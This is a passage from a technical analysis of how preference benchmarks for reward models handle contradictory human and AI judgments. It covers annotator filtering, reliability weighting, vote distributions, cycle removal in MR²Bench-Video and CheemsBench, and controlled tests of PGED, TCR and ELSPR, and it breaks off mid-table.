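This left 7,118 pairs. The weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the third. But the rise doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate, because the procedure discards dissenting votes before it measures agreement. Suppose five people vote −2, −1, −1, 3 and 3. The three most similar votes are −2, −1 and −1, so the pair stays in and the first response wins, even though the average of all five votes favours the second.

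In the 60/40 example, a simpler filter that drops every 3–2 vote would remove 58% of the prompts. Agreement would rise from 52% to 68%, even though users' preferences would be the same. The brief response would win 79% of the remaining prompts, up from 68% before filtering, making the key even less representative.

There is still a good argument for leaving divisive pairs out of a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares language models. In 42% of these, the models differed over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always favoured compliance. In six other comparisons, one model responded to an unclear prompt by asking what the user meant, and it lost five of them. The benchmark therefore penalises models for refusing or asking for clarification, even though developers may have good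 reasons to train them to do so.

Filtering can also target annotators. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which 60 crowdworkers gave probabilities that they would prefer one AI-generated image to another. The researchers removed anyone whose probabilities for X over Y and Y over X added up to more than 1.1, which left 29 people. The preferences kept the same direction but became stronger. Removing people for contradicting themselves is easier to defend than removing them for disagreeing with the majority.

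### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A builder can give some annotators more influence instead of removing others. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for this in 1979. It starts with the majority answers, estimates each annotator's error rates against them, and recalculates the answers with more weight on the accurate annotators. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

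Annotators' weights can differ a lot. If their errors are independent, the weights follow the same logarithmic formula as those for pairs with different flip rates, so one annotator who is right 90% of the time outvotes five who are right 60% of the time.

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, builds the same idea into the Bradley–Terry model:

P(annotator k picks i over j) = η_k · P(i beats j) + (1 − η_k) · P(j beats i)

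Here η_k is annotator k's reliability. An annotator with η_k = 1 follows the shared strengths, one with η_k = 0.5 answers at random, and one with η_k near 0 consistently picks the weaker response.

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, use a faster method based on which annotators tend to vote together. They tested it on simulated users who compared the movements of simulated robots, with flip rates mostly between 15% and 40%. In crowds of 7, 11 and 15 users, it produced fewer wrong labels than majority voting about 90% of the time. The improvement was usually no more than 4 percentage points, but it was larger when some users were much less reliable than others.

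The method needs every annotator to label every pair, which is too expensive for most benchmarks. Reliability estimates will be poor for annotators who have judged only a handful of pairs.

These models also assume that there is one right answer. In the 60/40 example, the users who prefer detail vote against the majority every time, so a reliability model scores them as almost always wrong. Crowd-BT would put their η near 0, and the method that Chhan and colleagues use would give them negative weights. Their votes for the detailed response would then count as evidence for the brief one.

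The same weights can also help identify groups of users with different goals. In another simulation, 11 users wanted a robot to run forward and 4 wanted it to jump. Early in training, the weights separated the two groups without any information about their goals. Later, once the robot could do both, the groups' votes no longer differed enough to tell them apart. Chhan and colleagues suggest learning a separate reward function for each group.

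### Keeping the distribution of votes

A builder can also use the split itself as the label. The 60/40 pair would then have the label 0.6, and a reward model would do well if it predicted a probability close to that. One common penalty for a predicted probability p is the log loss:

−0.6 · ln(p) − 0.4 · ln(1 − p)

| Predicted chance that a user prefers brief | Correct under the majority label? | Log loss (lower is better) |
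|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | yes | 0.67 |
| 0.45 | no | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | yes | 1.23 |

The overconfident model in the last row gets full marks when the majority label is used, and the model in the second row gets none. The second-row model scores better than the last-row model when the label is the distribution of annotators' judgments.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored disputed pairs about as decisively as pairs on which people agreed. They trained a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. On MultiPref, it was about as accurate as a standard model trained on majority labels (66.4% against 66.3%). Given one disputed and one undisputed pair, it would identify the disputed one 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model and 50% for guessing.

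The main obstacle is the cost of collecting enough votes. With five votes per pair, the measured share for a 60/40 split has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 96 votes. The vote distribution also doesn't show whether annotators disagreed because of taste or carelessness, so the builder would still need retests.

### One key or several

A benchmark that ranks reward models needs a rule for deciding which of them is right, and the simplest is a single answer key. When some people prefer a brief response and others a detailed one, a reward model that gives each response one score has to put one of them first. A developer who offers everyone the same chatbot must make the same choice, and going with the majority disappoints the fewest people on that prompt.

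This argument is strongest if the minority changes from prompt to prompt. If each user had an independent 60% chance of being in the majority on each prompt, the majority label would match each user's preference about 60% of the time. In the example, though, taste is a stable trait, so the same 40% of users are outvoted every time. The majority labels are identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires records of who cast each vote. Chhan and colleagues note that public preference datasets typically lack these records.

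A benchmark can publish a single answer key and still release the individual votes. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally came with only combined labels, and Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations. With individual votes, a benchmark can keep one leaderboard and also report accuracy separately for unanimous and split votes. If the release includes anonymous annotator IDs, other researchers can check whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority.

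## Two benchmarks built from cleaned human judgments

MR²Bench-Video and CheemsBench are reward-model benchmarks that use preference graphs to turn contradictory human judgments into an answer key. MR²Bench-Video deletes edges and gets a complete order of nineteen responses per question, although people judged most pairs only about once. CheemsBench merges cycles into ties, and about three pairs in ten have no order in its final key.

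### From 94,000 votes to 495 test items

Yang and colleagues started with 497 questions about 489 videos from YouTube and Vimeo. The questions cover topics such as actions, the order of events and visual details. Nineteen AI models answered each question. The paper names eighteen of them, from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro down to PLM-3B, a small open model.

Crowdworkers then saw a video, a question and two of the answers side by side, and chose the better answer or declared a tie. The 1,116 workers made about 94,000 judgments, an average of 84 each. Yang and colleagues combined the votes into one graph per question and cleaned the graphs with PGED, which two of the paper's five authors had helped develop.

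The published totals are below. The number of possible pairs and the last column are arithmetic from those totals.

| Stage | Total | Per question |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs of responses | 84,987 | 171 |
| Judgments | about 94,000 | about 190 |
| Edges in the combined graphs | 57,998 | 117 |
| Edges left after cycle removal | 45,036 | 91 |
| Test items with four responses | 495 | 1 |

If the workers' judgments were spread evenly, each pair got about 1.1 of them, and roughly nine pairs in ten got exactly one, so there were very few repeated judgments to average out noise. PGED is supposed to delete the edges with the smallest margins, but a pair with one vote always has a margin of 1, so the margins give PGED almost no basis for choosing which edges to delete. For nineteen responses, PGED's recovery theorem gives no guarantee below 292 judgments per pair.

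*LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset on the visual quality of compressed videos, has far more votes per pair than MR²Bench-Video. More than 15,000 people gave about 1.8 million responses, with at least ten for every pair. Collecting ten votes per pair for MR²Bench-Video would have taken about 850,000 judgments, nine times as many as Yang and colleagues had.

However, the final benchmark uses only four of the nineteen responses to each question. Four responses make six pairs, so the same 94,000 judgments could have given every pair in the test about 32 votes. Instead, only about 3,300 of the judgments directly compare two responses that appear together in a test item. The rest help indirectly, by showing how each of the four did against the other fifteen.

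Each response has about twelve edges on average before cleaning. This indirect evidence should be enough to separate good answers from bad ones, even if it doesn't help much in ranking answers of similar quality.

### A third of the pairs have no edge

If each pair has at most one edge, the 57,998 edges cover 68% of the pairs. The other 27,000 pairs could be ties, pairs whose opposite votes cancelled out, or pairs that nobody judged. Yang and colleagues don't report how they handled ties or opposite votes.

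Pairs that nobody judged probably explain little of the gap. If workers had received pairs completely at random, they would have missed about a third by chance and judged about 57,000, slightly too few to produce all the edges even with no ties. The paper also describes the design as balanced, so it seems more likely that workers judged nearly every pair and declared a tie about three times in ten.

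This would be a lot of ties compared with Huang and colleagues' video comparisons for MSBench, where only 40 of 600 judgments were ties. But two models can easily give the same correct answer to a question about a video, while two generated videos nearly always look different.

If Yang and colleagues gave opposite votes on a pair separate edges, as in PGED's published formula, the number of deletions includes some that only settled 1–1 votes and did not correct intransitive judgments.

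### What it means to delete 22% of the edges

Cycle removal deleted 12,962 edges, 22% of the total or about 26 per question. If PGED's heuristic deleted close to the fewest edges possible, no set of rankings could agree with much more than 78% of the edges.

This is a plausible level of disagreement for people comparing AI outputs. If workers shared one order and departed from it 22% of the time, two of them would agree on 66% of pairs, close to the 67% agreement Inbasekar and colleagues measured for their video comparisons. However, the true rate could be higher, because some wrong votes don't create a cycle and others make a wrong order look consistent.

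The right baseline for the 22% is the share of edges that the cleaning procedure would delete if the votes were random. That share is below 50% because the procedure picks the order after seeing the votes, so it can fit some of the noise. With 117 coin-toss edges among nineteen responses, ranking the responses by wins minus losses would contradict only about 34% of the edges (a rough calculation with the normal approximation). PGED's heuristic updates its counts after placing each response, so it would probably delete even fewer.

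The votes in MR²Bench-Video are therefore more consistent than coin tosses, but by less than it seems from the 78% of edges kept. Yang and colleagues don't report a random baseline, which would be easy to produce by randomizing the direction of each graph's edges, running PGED again and counting the deletions.

Such a baseline would show how much structure the votes have, but not whether PGED deleted the right edges. New workers would have to judge some of the deleted pairs to test that. If the deleted votes were mostly mistakes, most new workers would choose the other response. If the two responses were about equally good, the new votes would split evenly. If PGED had deleted the wrong edge of a cycle, the new workers would tend to repeat the original vote. Five new votes on each of 200 deleted pairs would take 1,000 judgments, about 1% of the original number. Yang and colleagues don't report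 collecting new votes on deleted pairs.

### How much of the ranking is arbitrary

After cleaning, about 91 of a question's 171 pairs have an edge. Many of the others still have an order because a chain of edges connects them.

Some pairs have no such chain in either direction. If the surviving edges were spread at random over the pairs, about 23 pairs per question (13%) would have none, and most of these would be close neighbours in the ranking.

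Yang and colleagues turn each cleaned graph into a ranking with a topological sort. They don't say how the software chose among several possible orders, or whether it used PGED's descendant count.

This matters because the benchmark mainly measures best-of-4 accuracy. Under the same assumption of randomly spread edges, the top two of four randomly chosen responses would have no chain between them in about 22% of items. In those items, the sorting procedure might have determined the "best" response without any judgment to support it. The real share could be higher or lower, since missing edges are unlikely to be random. Ties probably happen mostly between similar responses, which would leave more neighbours unordered.

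Anyone with the graphs could check this exactly by counting the items where the labelled best response has a path to each of the other three. A benchmark could then measure best-of-4 accuracy on those items alone.

The last step filtered the benchmark from 497 questions to 495. The paper doesn't give the criterion, but two questions are too few to change any score much.

Yang and colleagues avoided most of these problems in MR²Bench-Image, the companion benchmark of 240 questions about images. Annotators ranked all eight responses to a prompt from best to worst, so the labels could not form a cycle, whether or not people agreed more about images.

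Reward models score only around 50% on the video benchmark. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that video preferences are hard to predict, but errors in the answer key would lower the scores too.

### The same collection effort, used to rank models

Yang and colleagues write that workers cast the votes as part of the data collection for Molmo2, a family of open vision-language models from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. This origin helps explain the design with nineteen models.

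In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which people compared 21 models on 450 questions and 51 requests to caption a video. People wrote the questions, and the researchers filtered them by hand to favour open-ended ones. The study has over 105,000 ratings, with 501 for each pair of models, which works out at one rating per pair on each prompt.

One rating is weak evidence about which of two answers is better, but Clark and colleagues wanted to know which *models* people prefer, so they could pool ratings across prompts. With 501 votes on each pair of models, the share of wins has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and each model appears in about 10,000 ratings. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reported the strengths as Elo scores. Because the fit gives every model a single strength, they did not need to remove cycles.

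Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 1096, and PLM-3B had the lowest, 841. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means that people would prefer Gemini's answer only about 81% of the time. Molmo2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B are only 3 points apart, so people would prefer each one's answer about half the time. Knowing which model wrote an answer is therefore a poor substitute for judgments about the answer itself, and an answer key for each question needs evidence from that question.

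The two datasets clearly overlap, but MR²Bench-Video isn't simply a part of the Molmo2 study:

| | Molmo2 study | MR²Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 450 questions, 51 caption requests | 497 questions |
| Models | 21 | 19 |
| Judgments per pair of models | 501 | about 551 |
| Total judgments | over 105,000 | about 94,000 |
| Method | Bradley–Terry | PGED |
| What it ranks | models | responses to each question |

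All eighteen models that Yang and colleagues name are also in the Molmo2 study. Their list leaves out three models from that study, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Molmo2-O-7B, and the unnamed nineteenth model may be one of these. Nineteen models at 501 ratings per pair of models would give only about 85,700 ratings, so at least 8,000 of the judgments in MR²Bench-Video must come from outside the published study, perhaps from another round of the same collection. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

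### CheemsBench: careful annotation before the graph

*Cheems*, the paper that introduces CheemsBench, tries to remove disagreement before drawing any graph. The benchmark has 1,146 prompts from open Chinese datasets and 1,346 instructions from real users. Each prompt has five responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. Annotators could discard a response if large parts of it were meaningless, which sometimes happened when a model wrote poor Chinese.

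For each prompt, the researchers set five tasks, each of which asked for a comparison of three neighbouring responses. Five such tasks fit if the responses are arranged in a circle:

- 1, 2, 3
- 2, 3, 4
- 3, 4, 5
- 4, 5, 1
- 5, 1, 2

Each task compares three pairs, so the five tasks make fifteen comparisons of ten pairs. Neighbours on the circle are compared twice and the other pairs once. Each task produces a ranking, so contradictions can only arise between tasks.

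The annotators were 29 professionals with bachelor's degrees who completed about 40 of these tasks a day. At that rate, one pass through the benchmark's 12,460 tasks takes about 310 working days, or about 620 if two people do every task.

The annotation process had several steps:

1. An annotator scored each response from 0 to 5 using written guidelines on harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness.
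2. The annotator compared responses with the same score in pairs, with the option to call them equal.
3. The annotator combined these judgments into a ranking and checked it against the scores.
4. A second annotator worked on the same prompt independently, and the two had to reach 90% agreement. They discussed any differences, and more senior teams dealt with the ones they couldn't resolve.
5. One team of reviewers then checked 30% of the data, and a second team independently checked another 30%.

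Annotators could reach the 90% target through discussion, so it isn't comparable with the 67% and 77% agreement among people who compared videos without conferring. The researchers also told annotators to settle differences by the guidelines "rather than personal judgment", so the answer key reflects how well responses meet a particular standard more than what people like. For example, the harmlessness guidelines ask for adherence to "core socialist values", a criterion that annotators elsewhere would be unlikely to apply.

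A shared written standard helps with cleaning because annotators' remaining contradictions can more reasonably be treated as mistakes or close calls. Without such a standard, disagreement among crowdworkers may be a real difference in taste.

### Conflicts that remained

Even after this process, the conflict ratio between the original annotations and the final rankings was 20.0% for the open-source prompts and 21.6% for the human instructions.

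Cycle merging can turn an annotator's strict preference into a tie but can't reverse it, so the conflicts should be cases where an annotator picked a winner and the final key has a tie. These percentages are close to the 22% of edges that PGED deleted from MR²Bench-Video, but they also include correct judgments that merging turned into ties.

GPT-4o labelled the same prompts for comparison and had higher conflict ratios, 25.9% and 31.7%. *Cheems* concludes that GPT-4o is less consistent than the human annotators. But GPT-4o was given one pair at a time, while the human annotators ordered three responses at once, discussed their differences and had reviewers. A fair comparison would need individual annotators who judged each pair separately, without discussion.

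### The pairs that CheemsBench loses

Five responses make ten pairs, and the paper reports the number of comparisons left after excluding ties:

| | Open-source prompts | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,146 | 1,346 |
| Possible pairs | 11,460 | 13,460 |
| Pairs with a strict order | 7,838 | 9,762 |
| Share of pairs with a strict order | 68% | 73% |
| Conflict ratio | 20.0% | 21.6% |

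(The possible pairs and the shares are arithmetic.)

Contradictions explain only part of the loss. Annotators could also call two responses equal, and discarding a response would remove four pairs, although the paper still reports five responses per prompt. The open-source prompts lost more pairs despite a lower conflict ratio, so ties or discarded responses were probably more common there.

The algorithm treats a declared tie like a contradiction, so one annotator's tie can cancel another's strict preference. In one of the paper's examples, one annotator calls responses 2 and 3 equal and another prefers 3 to 2, so the key lists them as tied.

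The illustration's final ranking puts response 1 first, then 2 and 3 tied, then 4 and 5 tied. Eight of the ten pairs keep a strict order, so a reward model is tested on those eight. CheemsBench measures pairwise accuracy and exact match, which is the share of prompts on which the reward model gets every strict pair right.

Exact match gets easier as the number of ties grows. A random order of five responses has a 1 in 120 chance of matching a complete ranking, but a 1 in 30 chance of matching the ranking in the illustration. A reward model's exact-match score therefore depends partly on how often annotators contradicted each other. This is harmless when all reward models are tested on the same prompts, but it makes exact-match scores hard to compare between the two halves of the benchmark.

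Some evidence suggests that the key is useful. The researchers had 26 reward models each pick the best of 32 responses to new prompts. People judged the results on one set of 87 Chinese instructions, and GPT-4o judged them on two other sets. CheemsBench's scores for the reward models correlated more strongly with these judgments than scores from RewardBench or from a version of CheemsBench with GPT-4o's labels. This is good evidence for using human labels, but it doesn't show whether merging helped, because the comparison included no human-labelled version without merging.

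The researchers removed cycles differently for CheemsPreference, a much larger dataset for training reward models. GPT-4o labelled most of it, and the researchers then discarded judgments that contradicted the scores of a reward model trained on human labels. The remaining judgments can't form a cycle because they all follow the order of those scores. This would be a bad way to build a benchmark, since it would favour reward models that resemble the one used as a filter.

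### Deleting edges or merging cycles

The two benchmarks differ in much more than how their builders handled cycles:

| | MR²Bench-Video | CheemsBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 497 | 2,492 |
| Responses per prompt | 19, of which 4 are tested | 5 |
| Judges | 1,116 crowdworkers | 29 trained annotators |
| Comparisons per pair | about 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Response to a cycle | delete an edge | declare a tie |
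| Pairs with a strict order in the key | all | about 71% |
| Main measure | best-of-4 accuracy | pairwise accuracy, exact match |

The number of responses alone makes it hard to swap the two methods. If the roughly 26 contradictory edges per question in MR²Bench-Video were spread evenly over the pairs, cycles would connect all nineteen responses in nearly four questions out of five. Merging would make all nineteen tie, leaving nothing to test in those questions. Real contradictions probably cluster among similar responses, so merging would do less damage than this, but many questions would still have large groups of ties.

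Deleting edges instead would have given an order to up to 7,320 more pairs in CheemsBench, an increase of 42%. However, annotators called some of these pairs equal, and others have one vote in each direction. An algorithm can order such pairs, but there is no good reason to prefer one order to the other.

An arbitrary order makes all reward models look worse and more alike. Suppose 70% of pairs have a clear order, and two reward models get 80% and 75% of those right. If the order of the remaining pairs is arbitrary, both models get about half of them right, so they score about 71% and 67.5% on a complete key. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, and the extra pairs also add random variation to it.

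However, a key with ties leaves out mostly close comparisons. These can be important because a reward model has to make such fine distinctions when a developer uses it to choose among several decent responses. A reward model could do well on CheemsBench by separating good responses from bad ones, even if it was poor at choosing between two good ones. Collecting more votes on the close pairs would be better than either method, since the votes could show which pairs have a real majority and which are true ties.

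Deletion also hides how much of the ranking the annotators settled. Merging doesn't, because readers can judge this from the number of strict pairs in CheemsBench. In MR²Bench-Video, every item looks equally certain, whether its best response won all its comparisons or came first because of a tie-break. Publishing the original graph along with the answer key would fix this and let others apply a different method to the same votes.

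I would trust the CheemsBench key more on any single pair, because its annotators had guidelines and their work was reviewed.

### Human comparisons without cycle removal

Several other recent benchmarks rank AI systems from human comparisons without removing cycles. For example, *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI agents on remote-work projects, builds what it calls a preference graph, whose nodes are AI systems rather than single responses. The researchers compared each pair of systems on at least ten projects, averaged the preferences and fitted a Bradley–Terry model.

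Such studies still have to decide how to handle ties. Huang and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), a benchmark for videos that AI agents make by writing code, fits the Bradley–Terry model only to votes with a winner. Inbasekar and colleagues didn't allow ties. If a system wins six comparisons, loses two and ties two, counting ties as half-wins gives it a 70% win rate, while dropping them gives it 75%. The choice affects how far apart the systems look, and can change their order if some tie more often than others.

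*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) comes closer to resolving contradictions in individual labels. Annotators compared videos from nine AI models in pairs, with 36 pairs per prompt. They also rated videos individually, with five ratings per video. If the ratings clearly favoured one video but the pairwise label favoured the other, the researchers used the ratings.

Unlike PGED and cycle merging, this method uses evidence from outside the graph, so it can correct a wrong comparison that isn't part of any cycle. One weakness is that people use rating scales differently, although averaging five ratings should reduce the effect. The method also overrules a comparison only when the ratings clearly differ, so videos of similar quality can still form cycles.

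## Controlled comparisons: the same judgments with and without graph cleaning

Three research teams have tested graph cleaning by running the same experiment with and without it. Cleaning usually improved the results by one or two points out of 100, and some of that gain may be due to chance. AI models made the judgments in all of these experiments, though in one, people later judged some of the same data. The evidence therefore applies only indirectly to benchmarks such as MR²Bench-Video and CheemsBench, whose judges were people.

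### Choosing the best of ten responses

Hu and colleagues tested PGED on a task that closely resembles making a best-of-N answer key. An open model, Qwen2-72B, wrote ten responses to each question in five benchmarks: HumanEval (164 programming problems), MATH and GSM8k (400 math problems drawn from each), GAIA (over 450 questions for AI assistants) and AlpacaEval (805 general instructions). Three small models (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B) compared the responses in pairs, and the researchers scored the response that ranked first. AlpacaEval has no correct answers, so its score is a win rate judged by GPT-4o.

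| How the response was chosen | Average score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 51.29 | |
| By the best of the three judges (Mistral-7B) | 52.73 | 1.44 |
| By all three judges, cycles left in | 54.87 | 2.14 |
| By all three judges, cycles removed | 56.05 | 1.18 |

Combining judges helped almost twice as much as removing cycles. On HumanEval, removing cycles raised the score by 1.48 points, or two to three problems out of 164. Hu and colleagues averaged three runs but did not report how much the runs varied.

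The published version of the paper has a higher score for PGED, 56.98, but the same score without cycle removal, 54.87. This raises the gain from 1.18 to 2.11 points. Hu and colleagues don't explain the 0.93-point increase, which is almost as large as the original gain.

They also don't describe how they ranked the responses when a graph still had cycles. PGED's descendant count would work badly on such a graph, because all the responses on a common cycle have the same count and the alphabetical tie-break would choose among them. A builder who wanted to keep the cycles would more likely count the votes for each response. That method scored 53.73, so PGED beat it by 2.3 points in the first version and 3.3 in the published one, with gains on all five benchmarks.

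Better judges made a bigger difference than cleaning. When Hu and colleagues replaced the three small judges with larger models, PGED's average rose from 56.05 to 60.89. Most of this improvement came from AlpacaEval.

Cleaning can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. With only half of the pairs compared, PGED scored 54.91, about the same as the three judges scored with every pair compared and no cycles removed. This is partly due to how PGED selected the pairs, since it chose half of those pairs because they were hard to predict.

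### The eight-point gain on HumanEval

The largest improvement in choosing responses came when a single judge, Qwen2-72B, judged its own responses. Removing cycles raised its HumanEval score from 60.97 to 68.90, or from 100 correct programs to 113. The gains on the other four benchmarks were between 0.1 and 1.0 points.

The uncleaned score was unusually low. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, scored 67.24 on the same problems without cleaning. Some of the eight-point gain may therefore reflect the low starting score.

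The published version adds three classical methods that used the same judge. They were Elo, merge sort and the Bradley–Terry model. PGED's average was more than a point higher than any of theirs, but splitting the average shows where the lead came from (the last column is arithmetic from the published scores):

| Method, with Qwen2-72B as judge | HumanEval | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
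| No cleaning | 60.97 | 51.10 |
| Elo | 62.21 | 51.48 |
| Merge sort | 62.81 | 51.44 |
| Bradley–Terry | 62.83 | 51.65 |
| Cycle removal | 68.90 | 51.55 |

Outside HumanEval, cycle removal performed about as well as the classical methods and slightly worse than Bradley–Terry. With one judge, the case for deleting edges instead of fitting scores therefore depends on HumanEval's 164 programming problems.

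The result on those problems may still be real. ContraSolver, another method for finding the edges that cause contradictions, scored 65.42 on HumanEval with the same model. GPT-4o's graphs also had more cycles for programming than for mathematics, so cleaning may have had more to correct.

### Ranking thirty language models

Hu and colleagues also used PGED to rank 30 language models by their responses to AlpacaEval's questions, with four larger models as judges. For each question, they combined the judges' graphs, removed the cycles and ranked the 30 responses. They then merged the rankings for all the questions into one, using five methods, and compared the result with AlpacaEval's ranking.

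The average Spearman rank correlation (multiplied by 100) was 70.72 with the cycles left in and 72.50 with them removed. For 30 models, this is roughly the same improvement as moving one model from 12 places off its correct position to 8. All five methods of merging the rankings gained between 1.3 and 2.1 points.

The choice among those five methods mattered far more than cleaning did. After cleaning, the worst method reached 66.59 and the best 77.17, a difference about six times the average gain from cleaning.

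The order of the steps also mattered. When the researchers cleaned each judge's graph separately and then combined the rankings, the correlation was 67.27, lower than with no cleaning. This supports PGED's approach of adding up the votes before cleaning.

AlpacaEval's ranking comes from an AI judge. Hu and colleagues justify using it by its strong correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote. But the experiment shows that cleaning brought four AI judges closer to another AI judge, not necessarily closer to people.

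### Cleaning the rewards during training

Liu and colleagues tested their cleaning method, TCR, by training language models with it. For each of 1,000 user queries, the model being trained wrote a group of responses, and an AI judge, Qwen3-32B, compared every pair. The training rewarded each response for its wins minus its losses in the cleaned graph. The baseline used the plain win rate as the reward, without removing cycles.

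The design is useful because it includes a placebo, in which the researchers deleted edges at random. The scores below are win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, as judged by GPT-4.1. Each score is the mean of five training runs of Qwen3-14B, shown with the standard deviation.

| Basis of the reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Win rate, cycles left in | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Edges deleted at random | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
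| Conflicting edges reversed | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Rank Centrality | 49.9 ± 0.8 |
| Plackett–Luce | 51.5 ± 1.5 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

(Rank Centrality scores responses by how often a random walk on the graph visits them. Plackett–Luce extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer rankings.)

Deleting edges at random had no effect, so any benefit must depend on which edges the method deletes. But the benefit is uncertain. A t-test on the reported means and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.09 for the 1.3-point gap between TCR and the win rate, without correcting for the number of methods tested. TCR's 0.4-point lead over HodgeRank could easily be due to chance.

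Comparing HodgeRank with win rates also gives an idea of how noisy these results are. If every pair has a winner, HodgeRank scores are proportional to wins minus losses, so they become identical to win rates once the training method rescales scores within each group. The two methods can therefore differ only in how they treat ties, which made up about 8% of verdicts in Liu and colleagues' tests of AI judges. Yet the Arena-Hard scores for HodgeRank and win rates are 0.9 points apart, most of the gap between TCR and the baseline.

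Stronger evidence comes from repeating the comparison with four different prompts for the judge:

| Judge's prompt | Sets with a cycle | Judge's accuracy | Score, cycles left in | Score with TCR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 6.7% | 85.7% | 50.6 | 51.8 | 1.2 |
| P3 | 5.7% | 82.0% | 50.2 | 51.4 | 1.2 |
| P4 | 2.3% | 76.8% | 51.6 | 52.4 | 0.8 |
| P5 | 6.3% | 84.2% | 51.2 | 52.9 | 1.7 |

TCR did better every time. The average gain is 1.2 points. If all the training runs were independent, the standard error is about 0.3, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Both scores for P2 are about a point lower here than in the main results, although the model, prompt and training method appear to be the same.

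The second and third columns of this table come from tests on *RewardBench 2*, with four responses per prompt. P4 produced the fewest cycles but also the least accurate verdicts. Liu and colleagues explain that cautious prompts produce more ties, and a tie adds no edge that could form part of a cycle. A benchmark builder who chose the annotation instructions with the fewest cycles could therefore end up with worse labels.

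One would expect the method to produce a small gain. When a group has no cycle and no ties, the cleaned rewards equal the win rates after rescaling, so cleaning can affect the result only through groups with cycles. At the 2–3% flip rate estimated earlier for such judges, roughly 35–47% of groups of eight would have a cycle, and in many of those, cleaning would delete just one edge.

The gain on Arena-Hard came almost entirely from programming, as with Qwen2-72B and HumanEval. The code score rose from 49.0 with the win rate to 53.2 with TCR, while mathematics went from 47.0 to 47.2 and writing from 58.8 to 58.3. Liu and colleagues write that cleaning helps particularly with subjective tasks, but they base this on a comparison with methods that used other training procedures. In a second experiment, with the smaller Qwen3-8B, TCR's writing score was 0.6 points above the baseline's, a difference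 well within the noise.

TCR's clearest success was on MT-Bench, which scores conversation on a ten-point scale. First-turn scores rose from 7.58 to 8.06 with the larger model and from 6.89 to 7.46 with the smaller one, and both differences are several times their standard error. However, a reward that rated each response separately reached 7.93 and 7.32, so much of the improvement may have little to do with cycles.

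### Filtering a judge's training data

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, used graph cleaning to train a better AI judge. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, which compared the responses of 14 language models to AlpacaEval's questions. The filter works as follows:

1. The teacher sees each pair of responses in both orders. If it picks the same winner twice, the graph gets one edge. Otherwise it gets an edge in each direction, which counts as a tie.
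2. An algorithm finds the strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of responses in which a chain of edges leads from every member to every other. Cycle merging would declare each such group tied.
3. The filter instead orders the responses in each group by their number of wins.
4. It discards every judgment that disagrees with the resulting order.

Filtering kept about 80% of the judgments. Yu and colleagues trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the full data, the filtered data, and a random 80% of the data. They tested the copies on responses from seven other language models.

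Inconsistency was measured as the share of responses in a component of at least three, excluding components in which every pair was tied. Averaged over all the test sets, it was 64.3% for models trained on the full data and 50.5% for models trained on the filtered data. On the test set that matched each model's training data, random filtering left inconsistency almost unchanged (60.1%, against 59.9% for the full data), while the graph-based filter lowered it to 46.7%.

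These percentages are much higher than the 5–9% of prompts on which Liu and colleagues found cycles, partly because the measure is strict. A judge who notices only large differences might reasonably tie A with B and B with C, but prefer A to C. Each tie adds edges in both directions, so all three responses end up in one component and count as non-transitive. Ties can therefore raise this rate, whereas they lower Liu and colleagues' cycle rate, so the two rates aren't comparable.

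Much of the filter's success may also come from removing verdicts that depended on the order of the responses. Whenever the teacher changed its verdict after the two responses swapped places, the pair got edges in both directions, and step 4 discards at least one of the two judgments. A simpler rule that dropped such pairs, without looking for cycles, might have worked about as well. Yu and colleagues' control removed judgments at random, so it can't rule this out.

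Training on consistent labels made the models more consistent but only slightly improved their agreement with people. On about 650 questions that four people had each judged, agreement with the human majority rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about four questions. The teacher agreed with people more often than the filtered models did (68.9%), even though it was much less consistent, with an inconsistency of 68.0% by the same measure.

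### Did the filter remove errors or close calls?

The published version, *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adds a human evaluation. The evaluators agreed with one another on 52.6% of the data the filter kept and 34.4% of the data it discarded. The AI verdicts matched human opinion on 80.6% of the kept data and 51.2% of the discarded data.

People agreed with one another less about the discarded verdicts and accepted about half of them. This fits close calls much better than plain mistakes, since people should have agreed on the right answer and rejected the AI's verdict most of the time if it was plainly mistaken. The discarded verdicts could also be a mixture of the two, because a filter that deletes the wrong edge of a cycle removes a correct judgment and leaves the mistake in.

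Coin tosses between two responses would produce 50% agreement, so the 34.4% figure probably means that people could also declare a tie, or that only unanimous verdicts counted as agreement. If ties were possible, the 51.2% match would be better than chance.

With one judgment in five discarded, the same percentages show how well the filter worked as a detector of bad labels. Out of every 1,000 judgments, it would produce roughly these results:

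| | Matches human opinion | Conflicts with human opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kept (800) | 645 | 155 |
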